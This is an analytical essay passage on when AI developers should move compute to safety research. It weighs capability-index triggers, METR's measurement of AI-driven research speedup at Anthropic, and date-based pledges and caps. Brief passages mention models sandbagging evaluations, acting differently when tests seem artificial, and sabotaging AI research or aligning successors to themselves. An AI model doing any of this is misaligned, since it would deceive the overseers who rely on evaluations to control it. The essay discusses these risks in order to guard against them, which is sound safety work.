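The nuclear comparison has a different problem, which is that most of a nuclear plant's safety budget pays for equipment engineers know how to build, such as containment structures and backup cooling, while AI safety researchers are still looking for methods that work. The comparison does show that an industry can survive while spending a quarter of its capital on safety, which is useful in a political argument, but it doesn't show whether a quarter would be enough for AI.

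An index trigger can be useful even if its level is somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are. The time that a trigger at 205 leaves matters more. ptd cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that an AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would score about 210. Gan's scenario also ends there, so the trigger would fire about 5 points before the end.

How long those 5 points take depends on the pace of progress. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the index rises by about 17 points a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) uses a trend of 29 points a year for Anthropic's models on a version of the index. At these rates, models would go from 169 to 205 in 15 to 26 months, and from 205 to 210 in two to four months. The last 5 points would take even less time if automation speeds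 up AI research. A company that took three months to detect the crossing and move its compute might have no time left to use that compute.

ptd knows that 205 is late, and compares the proposal unfavorably with the AI Futures Project's plans. The argument for it is that companies might actually agree to it, and that a first commitment would make stricter ones easier. That seems reasonable as politics. It would be a mistake, though, to treat a 25 percent safety share at 205 as a weaker version of those plans, because it does not limit capability research. In Larsen and Dean's example of their own proposal, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute while other research rises only from 4 to 11 percent. A company could meet ptd's target with more than twice that much safety research, take all of it from customers, and develop new capabilities as quickly as before.

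### Scores that come in too low

A capability trigger also fails if the models that matter most are never tested, or if they score below their actual ability. METR's November update and its regular time-horizon measurements cover public models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may cause the organization to publish measurements late or skip some releases. A company can use a stronger model in its own research before anyone outside has tested it.

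There is a little evidence on the size of this gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a chart of index scores for public and unreleased models, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. dprkay noticed that two unreleased models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. But dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of one underlying model. An entirely new unreleased model could be further ahead, so three weeks is closer to a minimum than an estimate of the full gap.

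Outsiders could close much of this gap if they had access to internal models, and Lifland and colleagues propose that third parties run evaluations on them. Even with that access, a model may notice that a task looks artificial and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. It may also do worse than it can, either because the testers failed to draw out its abilities or because it has learned that a high score leads to restrictions. A high score is therefore better evidence than a low one, since a model that completes a dangerous task has the ability, but testers still have to explain a failure.

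### The gray zone

In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, under its Responsible Scaling Policy. They protect the model from theft and make it harder for users to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic activated them because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, even though test results had not shown that the model was dangerous.

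In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the drafting of the policy's third version writes that more than nine months later, and after a well-resourced randomized controlled trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The employee calls the space between these two findings a "grey zone" and expects AI developers to stay in it for a long time. On this view, it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act.

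More testing may not shrink the gray zone much. A trial can measure how much a model helps novices with laboratory work, but the risk of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, what else stands in their way, and whether they would succeed outside a trial. Experts who accept the same trial results could still disagree about all of these other factors.

A trigger's burden of proof can therefore matter more than its threshold. Suppose Anthropic had agreed to raise the share of compute it gives to safety when its models reached the weapons threshold. If it had to act unless it could show that risk was low, it would have moved the compute in May 2025. If it had to act only once the evidence showed that risk was high, it would still not have moved the compute nine months later. Nine months is half the takeoff period in Gan's scenario, and long enough for a lab to go from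 a tenth of the way up the capability scale to about halfway.

It is also impossible to tell whether the May 2025 decision was a false alarm. That makes triggers of this kind hard to improve, because a company can't look back at its past decisions and count the mistakes.

The same case provides the best evidence that milestones can move resources. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse without a policy very much like this one. The work required cooperation across many teams, including people with other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous, and the threshold gave them a common goal. The paper expresses less confidence that the goal deserved so much effort.

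The next set of safeguards went worse. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers once models reached higher thresholds, which Anthropic's leadership thought could happen within two years. The author saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or making a comparable sacrifice. Anthropic later rewrote the policy. A trigger for the safety share should be less vulnerable to this problem, because the company can comply by reassigning chips it already has, without first inventing a new defense.

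### Setting the threshold early

If nobody can identify the point at which models become dangerous, a company can choose a threshold that is clearly below it. The company then starts preparing when a model reaches the threshold, without having to prove that the model could cause a catastrophe. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI already encourages this kind of planning by calling on companies to define at least one risk tier that their models have not yet reached, as METR notes.

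The AI Futures Project's researchers would begin pacing before the Automated Coder, which they treat as roughly the latest point for aggressive pacing. In August they wrote that the US government could already require pacing with little setup time, and in November Lifland wrote that companies should begin "as soon as possible." One of their proposals would limit which models a company may use for AI research. They describe this as a cap on capability, but their best guess at a rule is that the model must have finished training perhaps nine months earlier, which an auditor could check without measuring capability.

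An early threshold produces more false alarms. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* warns that if a rule is burdensome and seems to bring little safety, employees will try to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, and safety policies in general will become unpopular. It also says that a company that slowed down alone, before it could show that the risk was high, might seem to be crying wolf. These are good reasons to keep the first shift modest, but weaker reasons to delay it. A company can return compute to its earlier uses if the danger turns out to be further away, but it can't recover months of safety research that it never did.

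An index can be used to estimate how early a trigger has to fire. In Gan's scenario, safety research needs at least 17 months even with all of a lab's compute. If the danger point is 210 and the index rises by 17 points a year, the trigger has to fire at about 186 to leave that much time. If the index rises by 29 points a year, the trigger has to fire at about 169. GPT-6 Astra already scores 169, so on this faster trend a company that doesn't plan to slow capability research should act now. These estimates assume a steady pace. Both thresholds would be lower if AI research sped up, and could be higher if the trigger also slowed capability research.

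## Can measured AI research speedup serve as the trigger?

A capability score makes a poor deadline if AI is speeding up AI research, because each further point takes less time than the last. A company could instead measure the pace of progress and give safety research more compute once AI has raised that pace by a set factor. Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold of this kind, set at a doubling, and the company declared in November 2026 that the threshold had been met.

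### Tasks, researchers and progress

"Speedup" can mean the time AI saves on a task, the amount of research a person gets done in a week, or the pace at which AI systems improve, and these measures can differ enormously.

Suppose AI lets an engineer write code eight times as fast, and writing code used to take half of the engineer's time. The rest of the job, such as choosing what to try and discussing the results, takes as long as before. If p is the fraction of the work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes, then

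speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

With p = 0.5 and k = 8, the engineer gets about 1.8 times as much done. Even instant coding would only double the engineer's output, because the other half of the work would still take its usual time.

The effect on AI progress is smaller still, partly because researchers also need chips for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress depends on labor to the power 0.55, so a 1.8-fold gain in labor without extra chips speeds up software progress by about 37 percent. Software is also only one source of AI progress, because developers improve AI systems by training them with more compute too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an illustrative year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so better software accounts for half of the progress. In such a year, 37 percent faster software progress raises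 the overall pace by 19 percent, which means an eightfold speedup in coding produces a 1.2-fold speedup in AI progress.

The same reasoning can be used to estimate how much research labor it takes to double the pace of progress. In the policy's example, ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, and doubled progress multiplies it by 81. If training compute still grows only threefold, better algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, or three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one. In Tadepalli's model, that takes 7.4 times as much research labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a range of roughly 4 to 9 from a similar calculation. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need increasing help to maintain the new pace.

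By the bottleneck formula, a 7.4-fold gain is possible only if AI speeds up at least 86 percent of researchers' work. The claim that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress is therefore much stronger than the claim that it has doubled researchers' productivity, and anyone defining a trigger has to specify which of the two it measures.

### Surveys, trials and code counts

The easiest way to measure productivity is to ask people. In METR's May 2026 survey of AI use, the median respondent reported that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the measure, and 3 times as fast. METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value, which makes sense if people use AI to speed through low-value tasks. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

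Reports from inside Anthropic give higher figures. On the forum LessWrong, wunan and others discussed an Anthropic model report in which heavy users of AI reported a median gain of twofold and a mean above threefold, and participants doubted those figures. By November, Cotra was citing informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models gave them a gain of about 12-fold. METR had already reviewed an Anthropic staff survey in May and concluded that it was little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the general difficulty of getting calibrated answers. If a survey could trigger a cut in capability research, many respondents would also have a stake in the result.

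METR's 2025 trial is the best-known reason to distrust such reports. METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet believed afterward that it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current AI, but the gap between believed and measured speed may well persist. METR reported newer data in February 2026, but trials of this kind have become harder to run because many developers no longer want to do some of their work without AI. If they hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will underestimate its effect. Even a perfect trial would measure only how long people take on tasks.

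Counting output avoids asking for anyone's opinion. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as before, but that increase is consistent with very different speedups in coding, as Kwa showed in an analysis METR published in July. Some of Kwa's colleagues there disagree with the assumptions. The bottleneck formula assumes that research needs a fixed mix of code and other work. If it did, and coding took half of researchers' time, the amount of code could not even double. Since it rose eightfold, researchers must have changed how they work, for example by testing ideas in code that they would once have argued about.

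In Kwa's model, code can partly replace other work. The table below gives three cases, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time on code and now divide their time in the most productive way. The 23-fold figure is Kwa's, and the other values follow from the same kind of model.

| How easily code replaces other work (elasticity of substitution) | Coding speedup that would produce eight times the code | Gain in total research labor |
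|---|---|---|
| Poorly (0.5) | 23-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Moderately (1) | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Easily (2) | 4.8-fold | 2.9-fold |

The total gain barely changes across almost any coding speedup. A code count may therefore be a better measure of researcher productivity than it seems, provided the code is as useful as it used to be. Anthropic doubts that it is, and a company could easily inflate or shrink the count by changing how its models write code. If labor did increase 2.8-fold, the overall pace of AI progress would rise about 1.4-fold under the same assumptions as before.

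Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's September figure. If Claude did that 26 percent instantly and helped with nothing else, productivity would be 1.35 times as high. The real gain is probably larger, since Claude also assists with work that people lead.

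No single number captures all of this, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking many metrics. These include how researchers spend their time, how much research spending goes to machines instead of people, and how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions. The paper calls for governments to collect the sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

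Their most useful idea for a trigger is to measure safety research and capability research separately. If AI makes capability researchers four times as productive and safety researchers twice as productive, safety falls behind even though both teams have sped up. A company could ask both teams the same survey questions at almost no extra cost. The answers would still be unreliable, but a bias common to both teams would matter less in the comparison.

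### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The instruments discussed so far measure tasks, people or output. To measure the pace of AI progress, researchers can plot models' scores on a capability index against time, fit separate lines to an earlier and a later period, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. METR did this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI) in the assessment it published on November 5, 2026.

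METR staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from mid-August to late October, working roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic also shared metrics from both stages of training, its own analyses of speedup and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

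METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The AECI slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier slope, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

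Including models from all developers brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR's possible explanations for the difference were that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Either way, a company has to decide in advance whether its trigger uses its own slope or the industry's, because in November 2026 a trigger set at 1.7 would have fired on Anthropic's slope but not on the industry's.

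METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, although other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. That fits the slope, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

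Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Its agreement with METR allowed it to remove any non-public information, and it said it did so because this material could accelerate other developers. Cotra notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, and Mowshowitz says they also cover the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. METR said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

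### How strong is the evidence?

The public evidence for a doubling is weaker than the headline number suggests. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 makes some acceleration likely, but it doesn't establish whether the pace has doubled. Three companies that each promised to act at a factor of two could respond to this result differently. A company that acts when its best estimate reaches two would be just short at 1.9. One that acts only when the whole interval lies above two would still be far from acting. One that acts unless it can rule out a doubling should already have moved its compute. A trigger based on measured speedup therefore needs a stated confidence level as well as a threshold.

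The shape of the trend is also disputable. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit well with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Unlike a lasting change of pace, a one-time jump from training a larger model needn't happen again. The jump may also have had little to do with automation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains it could identify to human research, not AI assistance.

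Even a lasting change of pace might have another cause. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's pace of progress on the ordinary ECI also roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. This would also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when all developers are included, since OpenAI had already raised the industry's pace during METR's baseline period.

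I expect the two explanations to leave different traces in Anthropic's internal data, but outsiders can't see enough of it to choose between them.

METR's staff saw more of it and still leaned toward AI as the main cause, which should count as some evidence for that explanation. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for it.

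More published data could narrow the disagreement. In November, OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's. Because this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, an acceleration that appears in the index but not in the loss would suggest that the gains came from the later stage of training. The comparison still wouldn't show whether people or AI systems had made the improvements.

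Another reason for caution is that raising the overall pace 1.7-fold would require AI to make research labor about 4.9 times as productive. The same assumptions turn an eightfold increase in code into only a 2.8-fold productivity gain. Anthropic's staff report gains even larger than 4.9-fold, but METR's trial gives reason to doubt such self-reports. The code count covers the second quarter, and AI may have helped much more by October. Together, these measures support a substantial and growing speedup, but leave its size uncertain enough to matter for a trigger.

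### Anthropic's threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, offers two ways to reach its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the baseline rate. The new rate has to be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest progress it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
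- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Some of this wording makes the threshold easy to reach. Automation only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, so a twofold total speedup could qualify even if AI alone would have produced a 1.7-fold speedup. The word "expect" also lets Anthropic act on a forecast. But the wording doesn't specify an index or a confidence level, so two careful people with the same data could disagree about whether the threshold has been met.

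METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by mid-July. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment and did not see the unredacted version, wrote on November 6 that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) uses the filings for Anthropic's stock offering to trace how the company reached its own decision in stages. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, in the report on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." A day later, it told investors that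 it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The last two statements are compatible, because a company can expect a doubling that no current model demonstrates. But Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The news that the threshold had been met appeared in the second amendment to a long financial document, so engineers, regulators and rival companies who might act on it had to look there, as investors did.

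### What crossing it requires

The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold:

- Fund and complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- Log all critical AI development activity, and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behavior by people or AI systems, and training that departs from the principles Anthropic has published for its models.
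- Assess its models' alignment systematically, using interpretability and adversarial testing.
- Make its internal testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined.
- Publish risk reports on this work, with review by at least one qualified outside party.

None of these items directly changes the safety share. The alignment assessments are clearly safety research, and the security projects might be too, but the policy sets no minimum for either. Searching logs also takes compute, but it is closer to monitoring than to research. Anthropic's compute spending is also growing so fast that it could pay for everything on the list without raising the safety share.

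The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong case that attackers, malicious employees and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Nobody yet knows how to make that case for very capable models, so a company that took the recommendation seriously might have to spend far more on safety or slow down. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

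When Anthropic declared the threshold met, it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications." A trigger should settle those implications in advance. Anthropic could add one sentence to the threshold specifying the share of research labor that must go to safety. The policy also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, with milder requirements. A rule that raised the safety share by a few percentage points at a 1.3-fold speedup, and by more at a twofold speedup, would fit this suggestion.

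### Acceleration before the trigger

A change in the rate of progress takes a long time to measure. Anthropic's models now gain about 29 AECI points a year, so they gained about 15 a year before the 1.9-fold acceleration. After three months, models on the faster trend would score only about 3.4 points above the old trend, roughly twice the gap that dprkay found between versions of what appeared to be the same model. METR published its estimate 13 months after the faster period began.

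The estimates also rose as new models arrived. Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before he wrote, put the speedup at 1.5 or more, that a later report on a Haiku model gave about 1.7, and that METR's data raised this to 1.9. The increase probably reflects an acceleration that had already happened but hadn't been fully measured, since research at Anthropic is unlikely to have sped up that much in six weeks. The models that produce a high estimate also come from research done months earlier, and dprkay expects a fairly long delay before a new model's help with research shows up in its successors.

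Little time may remain after the November reading. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. One version of their model gives a median of February 2027. If Anthropic had started moving compute on November 10 and taken three months, it would have finished also in February. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Gan calls for at least 17 months of all-out safety research, which would end in April 2028 if it began on November 10.

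These forecasts rely heavily on METR's estimate. If the skeptics are right about the cause of the acceleration, more time remains, but the trigger would have been a false alarm. The trigger matters most, and leaves the least time, when the doubling really comes from AI doing research.

Acting on expected speedup could help, but only if the forecasts are good. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold this year. A company that relied on either forecast would not have acted early. Anthropic had better information about its own future models, but Zinner notes that the company's redactions kept METR from publishing its forecasts. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the company expected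 the doubling in November or months before.

A lower trigger level would also give a company more time. Lifland and colleagues ran one version of their model with an AI-driven speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, so a trigger at that level would come about six months before November's reading. But nobody could have confirmed that speedup from the index. With the same proportional uncertainty as METR's estimate, a measured speedup of 1.2 would have an interval from about 0.95 to 1.8, which includes 1.0, meaning no speedup. To gain those six months, a company would have to act on surveys, code counts and the share of research that AI leads, and accept the risk of moving the compute too soon.

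## Can a calendar date serve as the trigger?

A company can use a calendar date as the trigger even if it can't tell how much AI is speeding up its research. It could commit to raising safety's share of compute on a set date, such as January 1, 2027. It could promise to devote a set amount of compute to safety over a fixed period, as OpenAI did in 2023. Or it could wait a fixed time before using each new model for AI research, as Anthropic agreed to try in November 2026.

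A date needs no tests, surveys or index, and nobody can reasonably dispute whether it has arrived. It also lets a company have its experiments ready on the day. A company that watches a capability score may need three months to notice that the score has crossed the threshold, decide what to do and reassign its chips. In Gan's scenario, a three-month delay when capability is a quarter of the way up the scale removes more than a third of the benefit of a larger safety share.

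### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got it.

The pledge was based on the compute OpenAI had secured by that July, so it did not grow with later purchases. The amount was also unclear. One person familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the pledge could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

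These readings differ a lot, and under all of them safety's share shrinks as compute grows. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its compute doubled each year after that, to 200, 400 and 800 units. The table shows what safety's share of all compute would be under each reading, with a true 20 percent share for comparison.

| Version of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of the four-year total |
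|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| 20 percent of each year's compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Even the most generous fixed amount falls from 20 percent of OpenAI's compute to 2.5 percent. If compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending does now, the same 20 units would be 0.3 percent by the fourth year. If "secured" compute included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the pledge would be larger, but any later order would still dilute it.

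In practice, OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and about half a dozen people told Kahn that the team's budget never came close to the promised level. Managers routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. Tech Brew, summarizing a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share of compute at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. In May 2024, ten months into the four years, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

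The pledge's four-year period made the shortfall hard to challenge. A budget of 1 or 2 percent falls far short if the pledge meant 20 units a year, but if most of the compute was due in the fourth year, OpenAI still had until July 2027 to catch up. A minimum for every quarter would have exposed the problem by the end of 2023. Back-loading also gives up the advantage that Gan finds in doing safety research early. Most of the pledged compute would have arrived between July 2026 and July 2027, around when Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers.

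Also, no one outside OpenAI's management had authority over the pledge. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute, so once he left, the team had little chance of getting what the company had promised.

### A cap from January 2027

Larsen and Dean propose a limit that starts on a set date, January 2027. It would hold capability research to 15 percent of a company's compute instead of setting a budget for safety, and an outside auditor would check the company's reports. They think the resulting delay of roughly a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to put a more durable policy in place, such as an international agreement. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

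A rough check with Gan's equations gives a delay of the same order. If a lab cuts capability research from 50 to 15 percent of compute at the Automated Coder, the takeoff period lengthens by 7.4 months, from 18 to 25.4. Larsen and Dean's example starts from a higher share, 64 percent, so their cap removes more research.

The proposal came out in mid-November, so January was about the earliest companies could start. Forecasts hardly matter for a date that close, because little can change in six weeks. But such a date is barely a trigger, because a company that accepts the proposal has decided to act now and needs the intervening weeks to start logging its workloads and sorting capability research from everything else.

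The cap also doesn't set how much of the freed compute goes to safety. In Larsen and Dean's example, 32 of the 45 percentage points cut from capability research go to customers, and only about 7 go to research that doesn't advance capabilities. A company that wanted to spend the extra year on safety research would need a second rule to reserve compute for it.

### Making new models wait

A fixed delay before a new model is allowed to do research requires no forecast of when the model will arrive, because the delay starts when the model is ready. Lifland and colleagues suggested a nine-month delay, which would slow progress and also postpone the point at which AI systems can sabotage AI research or align the next model to themselves.

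A fixed delay automatically becomes stricter when progress speeds up. At Anthropic's current pace on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a nine-month delay would keep its research models about 22 points behind its newest model. At its pace before the recent acceleration, the gap would have been 11 points.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a shorter wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment. At the current pace, the index changes by about one point in 14 days.

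Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The second is delayed more because the waiting model would have helped build its successor, which then has to wait too. Lifland generously assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement. If it covered only models that a company chose to call new, the company could avoid the wait by continually updating an old one.

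How such a wait affects safety research depends on its wording. Amodei's version bars a new model from enhancing the capabilities of future models for 60 to 90 days, but lets it do safety research. This would shift a company's best AI researcher to safety with little loss to capability research, which older models could continue. But it would also give safety research to the model whose behavior the company understands least. The nine-month rule covers AI research in general, so it appears to bar new models from safety research too. That reduces the risk of sabotage but leaves safety researchers with weaker tools.

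A wait and a cap also differ in timing, since caps slow research immediately while the benefits of a wait are more structural and long-term. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo of the AI Futures Project consider caps about as good as waits or slightly better overall. Ignoring politics, they would use both.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic announced its 14-day wait together with a delay of its next model's pretraining from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The number of employees doesn't indicate how much compute or AI labor moved with them.

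In a passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both can be true, because a competitor may well gain six weeks on Anthropic's next large model while Anthropic's research into better methods continues and makes that model stronger when training starts.

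The delay was also a one-off decision. No rule set in advance required it, and none determines when Anthropic would delay again. In September, after earlier temporary slowdowns, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" was needed. A commitment tied to a calendar date would at least be predictable.

### How far the forecasts move

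A company that wants to raise the share of its research labor spent on safety a year before AI automates AI research needs a forecast of when that automation will happen. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are useful for testing this idea because the group revises them publicly several times a year.

In *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would instead happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

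By April, the forecasts were moving earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because of new test results. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of how long a task an Automated Coder would have to complete reliably, from three years of human work to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

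In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence. Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, gave a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, the next update said that all its authors considered one likely in 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

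The methods in that November update still give estimates more than a year apart, from February 2027 for one version of the group's main model to mid-2028 for a trend in researchers' own reports of how much AI raises their productivity.

Forecasts could move later again, because METR's estimate may partly reflect a one-time jump and growth in compute could slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to compute growth. Under that assumption, halving compute growth would make a year of expected progress take two years. The model excludes the possibility that AI research accelerates itself without more compute, which is the case that worries the AI Futures Project most.

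The forecasts used to set a date rest on the same time horizons, surveys and speedup estimates that make other triggers unreliable. By the time the date arrives, those measurements may also be years old.

### A year early or a year late

Suppose a company plans to act on the day it expects the Automated Coder to arrive. It could raise safety research from 5 to 20 percent of all compute, taking the extra compute from customers, or cut capability research from 50 to 15 percent. The table shows the results under Gan's parameters if the Automated Coder arrives on that day, a year earlier, or a year later. The calculation for the late arrival assumes that Gan's equations for compute and research also hold in the year before takeoff.

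| When the Automated Coder arrives | Months from the date to the end of takeoff at full speed | Cut in final hazard from the larger safety share | Delay from the capability cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year later than forecast | 30 | 54% to 73% | 9.0 months |
| As forecast | 18 | 54% | 7.4 months |
| A year earlier than forecast | 6 | 23% | 3.7 months |

If AI arrives a year early, the company loses more than half the benefit of the larger safety share and about half the delay from the cap. If it arrives 18 months early, the company loses all of both, because takeoff ends as the trigger fires. Kokotajlo's forecast moved by about 18 months between January and April. If takeoff lasted nine months, the company would lose both with an error of only one year.

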